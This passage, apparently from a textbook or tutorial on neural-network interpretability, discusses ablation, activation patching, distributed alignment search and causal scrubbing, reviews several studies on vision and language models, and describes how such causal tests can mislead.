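The digit classifier's detectors respond selectively and also matter to the output. In other networks, the two don't always go together. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation on its favourite class, *μ_max*, with its average on all the others, *μ_rest*:

*selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)*

A unit that averages 8 on one class and 2 on the others scores 0.6 for selectivity. The researchers then ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted how much removing it affected the network overall.

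This seems to conflict with the face-recognition study, in which units that responded more strongly to faces also mattered more for recognising them. The studies differ mainly in what the researchers measured after ablation. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, a unit that is essential to one class and irrelevant to the others can change overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

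In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. For ski resorts, the most important units included detectors for snow and mountain tops. When they zeroed the top 20, accuracy at deciding whether a scene was a ski resort fell from 81.4 to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy over all the classes barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. When they zeroed the other 492 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 per cent.

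*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) makes the same point about single units. It confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but found that selectivity is a good predictor of the unit's importance for particular classes. Researchers should therefore score an ablation on the inputs the hypothesis is about, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did. Even then, a unit's selectivity is only a reason to test it.

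### Comparing kinds of direction

The same tests can compare single units with principal components and the features of sparse autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues made this comparison in language models. For each task, they proposed an internal variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. They copied the directions thought to carry it from one run to another and counted how often the model gave the predicted answer.

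For principal components, autoencoder features and single dimensions of the embedding, a trained mask selected the directions that worked best. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns the directions by maximising the intervention's success on training examples. The simplest baseline copies the whole embedding. The table gives the success rates for Gemma-2, a small Google model, averaged over layers. ARC is a set of school science questions, and the colour questions are simple multiple-choice questions that already state the answer.

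| Directions copied | ARC: answer | ARC: position | Colours: answer | Colours: position | Addition: carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% | 76% | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| Single dimensions | 82% | 63% | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Principal components | 78% | 64% | 63% | 55% | 33% |
| Autoencoder features | 70% | 54% | 76% | 48% | 32% |
| Whole embedding | 63% | 43% | 62% | 43% | 30% |

Principal components did about as well as single dimensions on ARC and much worse on the answers to the colour questions, where the researchers had only about 100 examples. Autoencoder features did worse than single dimensions in every column except "carried", where all the methods were at chance. This suggests that a feature can be easier to interpret without being a better way to intervene on the computation. The autoencoders were published ones with no special training for these tasks, and the same ranking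 may not hold in vision models.

The mask could also choose any component that improved the result, regardless of its variance, which a plot doesn't do. The components' scores therefore don't support keeping only those with the largest variance. That has to be tested separately, by rerunning the network on the first *k* components.

The failed test on addition gives no evidence that Gemma-2 uses the carrying procedure, although that procedure is a natural guess about how a model adds. The variable might still exist somewhere the researchers didn't search. A failed intervention counts against the combination of the hypothesis and the chosen location and directions, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

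### How causal tests can mislead

*Unusual combinations of activations* are a risk even when every value is realistic. Take the made-up layer in which three breeds of dog give (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a car gives (1, 1, 1). Copying the first unit from a car to a dog of the second breed gives (1, 1, 0). The next layer computes

*car = max(0, 1 + 1 + 0 − 2) = 0*

*breed 2 = max(0, 1 − 1 − 0) = 0*

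The dog disappears and no car takes its place. No ordinary image of one object produces this combination, so the result may not mean that the first unit suppresses the second breed. Copying all three units avoids this problem but gives less precise information. Using chosen donors carries less risk than using zeros or noise, and checking the altered embedding's distance from its nearest real neighbours also helps.

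*Backup pathways* can hide a unit's importance. If a later unit computes *max(h₁, h₂)* and both inputs are 1, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to 0. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup pathways in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how GPT-2 chooses the right name to complete a sentence. When they ablated the attention heads that normally supply the name, other heads partly compensated. Backup pathways may also explain why suppressing SALVE's tower feature had a weak effect on churches.

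A unit may therefore matter even if ablating it alone has no effect. Removing units in groups can reveal a backup, but there are too many groups to try them all. The same problem affects patching. Mueller and colleagues note that measuring each connection separately may not predict the effect of removing many together, which may be one reason why exact patching didn't always beat approximations that need less computation. The digit classifier avoided the problem because only a weighted sum comes after its 200 units.

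Patching along a direction can produce an effect through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose a layer has two units, *h₁* and *h₂*, and the output equals *h₂*. On real images, *h₁* is 1 when there is a stroke and 0 otherwise, but it has no effect on the output, while *h₂* is always 0. Neither unit carries information about strokes to the output.

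Patching along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from an image with a stroke, (1, 0), to one without, (0, 0), gives the embedding (0.5, 0.5), because the donor lies 0.71 further along this direction. The output rises from 0 to 0.5. The stroke changes the position along the direction through the first unit, but the patch also turns on the dormant second unit, which raises the output. The direction therefore appears to carry the property to the output, although copying the whole embedding would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in a language model. Methods such as DAS are particularly prone to finding such directions, because they search for whatever direction makes the intervention succeed.

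In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute the diagnosis. They show that the definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations, and attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their objection is a good reason not to reject a direction just because part of it has no effect on the output. But the two-unit example shows that a successful patch needn't follow the network's usual route. Comparing the patch with one of the whole layer is a simple precaution. If patching the whole layer has no effect but patching one direction does, the direction's effect needs an explanation, though opposing effects within the layer could also produce this result.

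Incomplete hypotheses can pass because they leave so much untested. If the hypothesis were only that the digit classifier's 200-unit layer determines its answer, scrubbing would exchange whole embeddings between images with the same answer, and agreement would be 100 per cent. The hypothesis is true but explains almost nothing. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, copying the whole embedding likewise transferred the answer to ARC questions every time in Gemma-2's best layer. A scrubbing score is therefore informative only with a description of what the test replaced.

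Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's test replaced a great deal, but only in one layer, so it doesn't show how the convolutional layers turn pixels into a similarity score. Because it uses ordinary digits, it also can't show whether the network computes L1 distance or the dot product. Images invented to give different results on the two measures would test this better. Mueller and colleagues' scores exclude examples that the model gets wrong, so an explanation could do well on their benchmark without accounting for the model's mistakes.

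### Choosing a test

In the table, a run means one pass of a set of images through the part of the network downstream of the change. Recording the original activations takes one more pass.

| Question | Cheapest adequate test | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a unit just before the logits affect the answer? | Multiply its change from rest by its output weight | No further runs | Treating zero as the resting level |
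| Does a unit in an earlier layer matter? | Ablate it at its resting level, and score each kind of image separately | One run per unit | A backup hides the effect, or an average over all classes does |
| Do two groups of units have separate jobs? | Ablate each group, then both | Three runs, plus random groups as a control | General damage looks like a specific effect |
| Which units carry a particular difference between two images? | Attribution patching to make a shortlist, then exact patching | A few passes with gradients, then one run per unit on the shortlist | The gradient misses units that are switched off |
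| Does a direction carry a property to the output? | Patch along it, and compare with a patch of the whole layer | Two runs per set of donors | The patch turns on a dormant direction |
| Does the explanation account for a whole layer? | Causal scrubbing within that layer | One run per draw of donors, after assigning a role to every unit | The hypothesis permits too few replacements, or another hypothesis predicts the same ones |
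| Does it account for the whole network? | Causal scrubbing from the output back to the pixels | Many runs per image, and much more work to state the hypothesis | Early layers remain unexplained, so the test leaves them intact |
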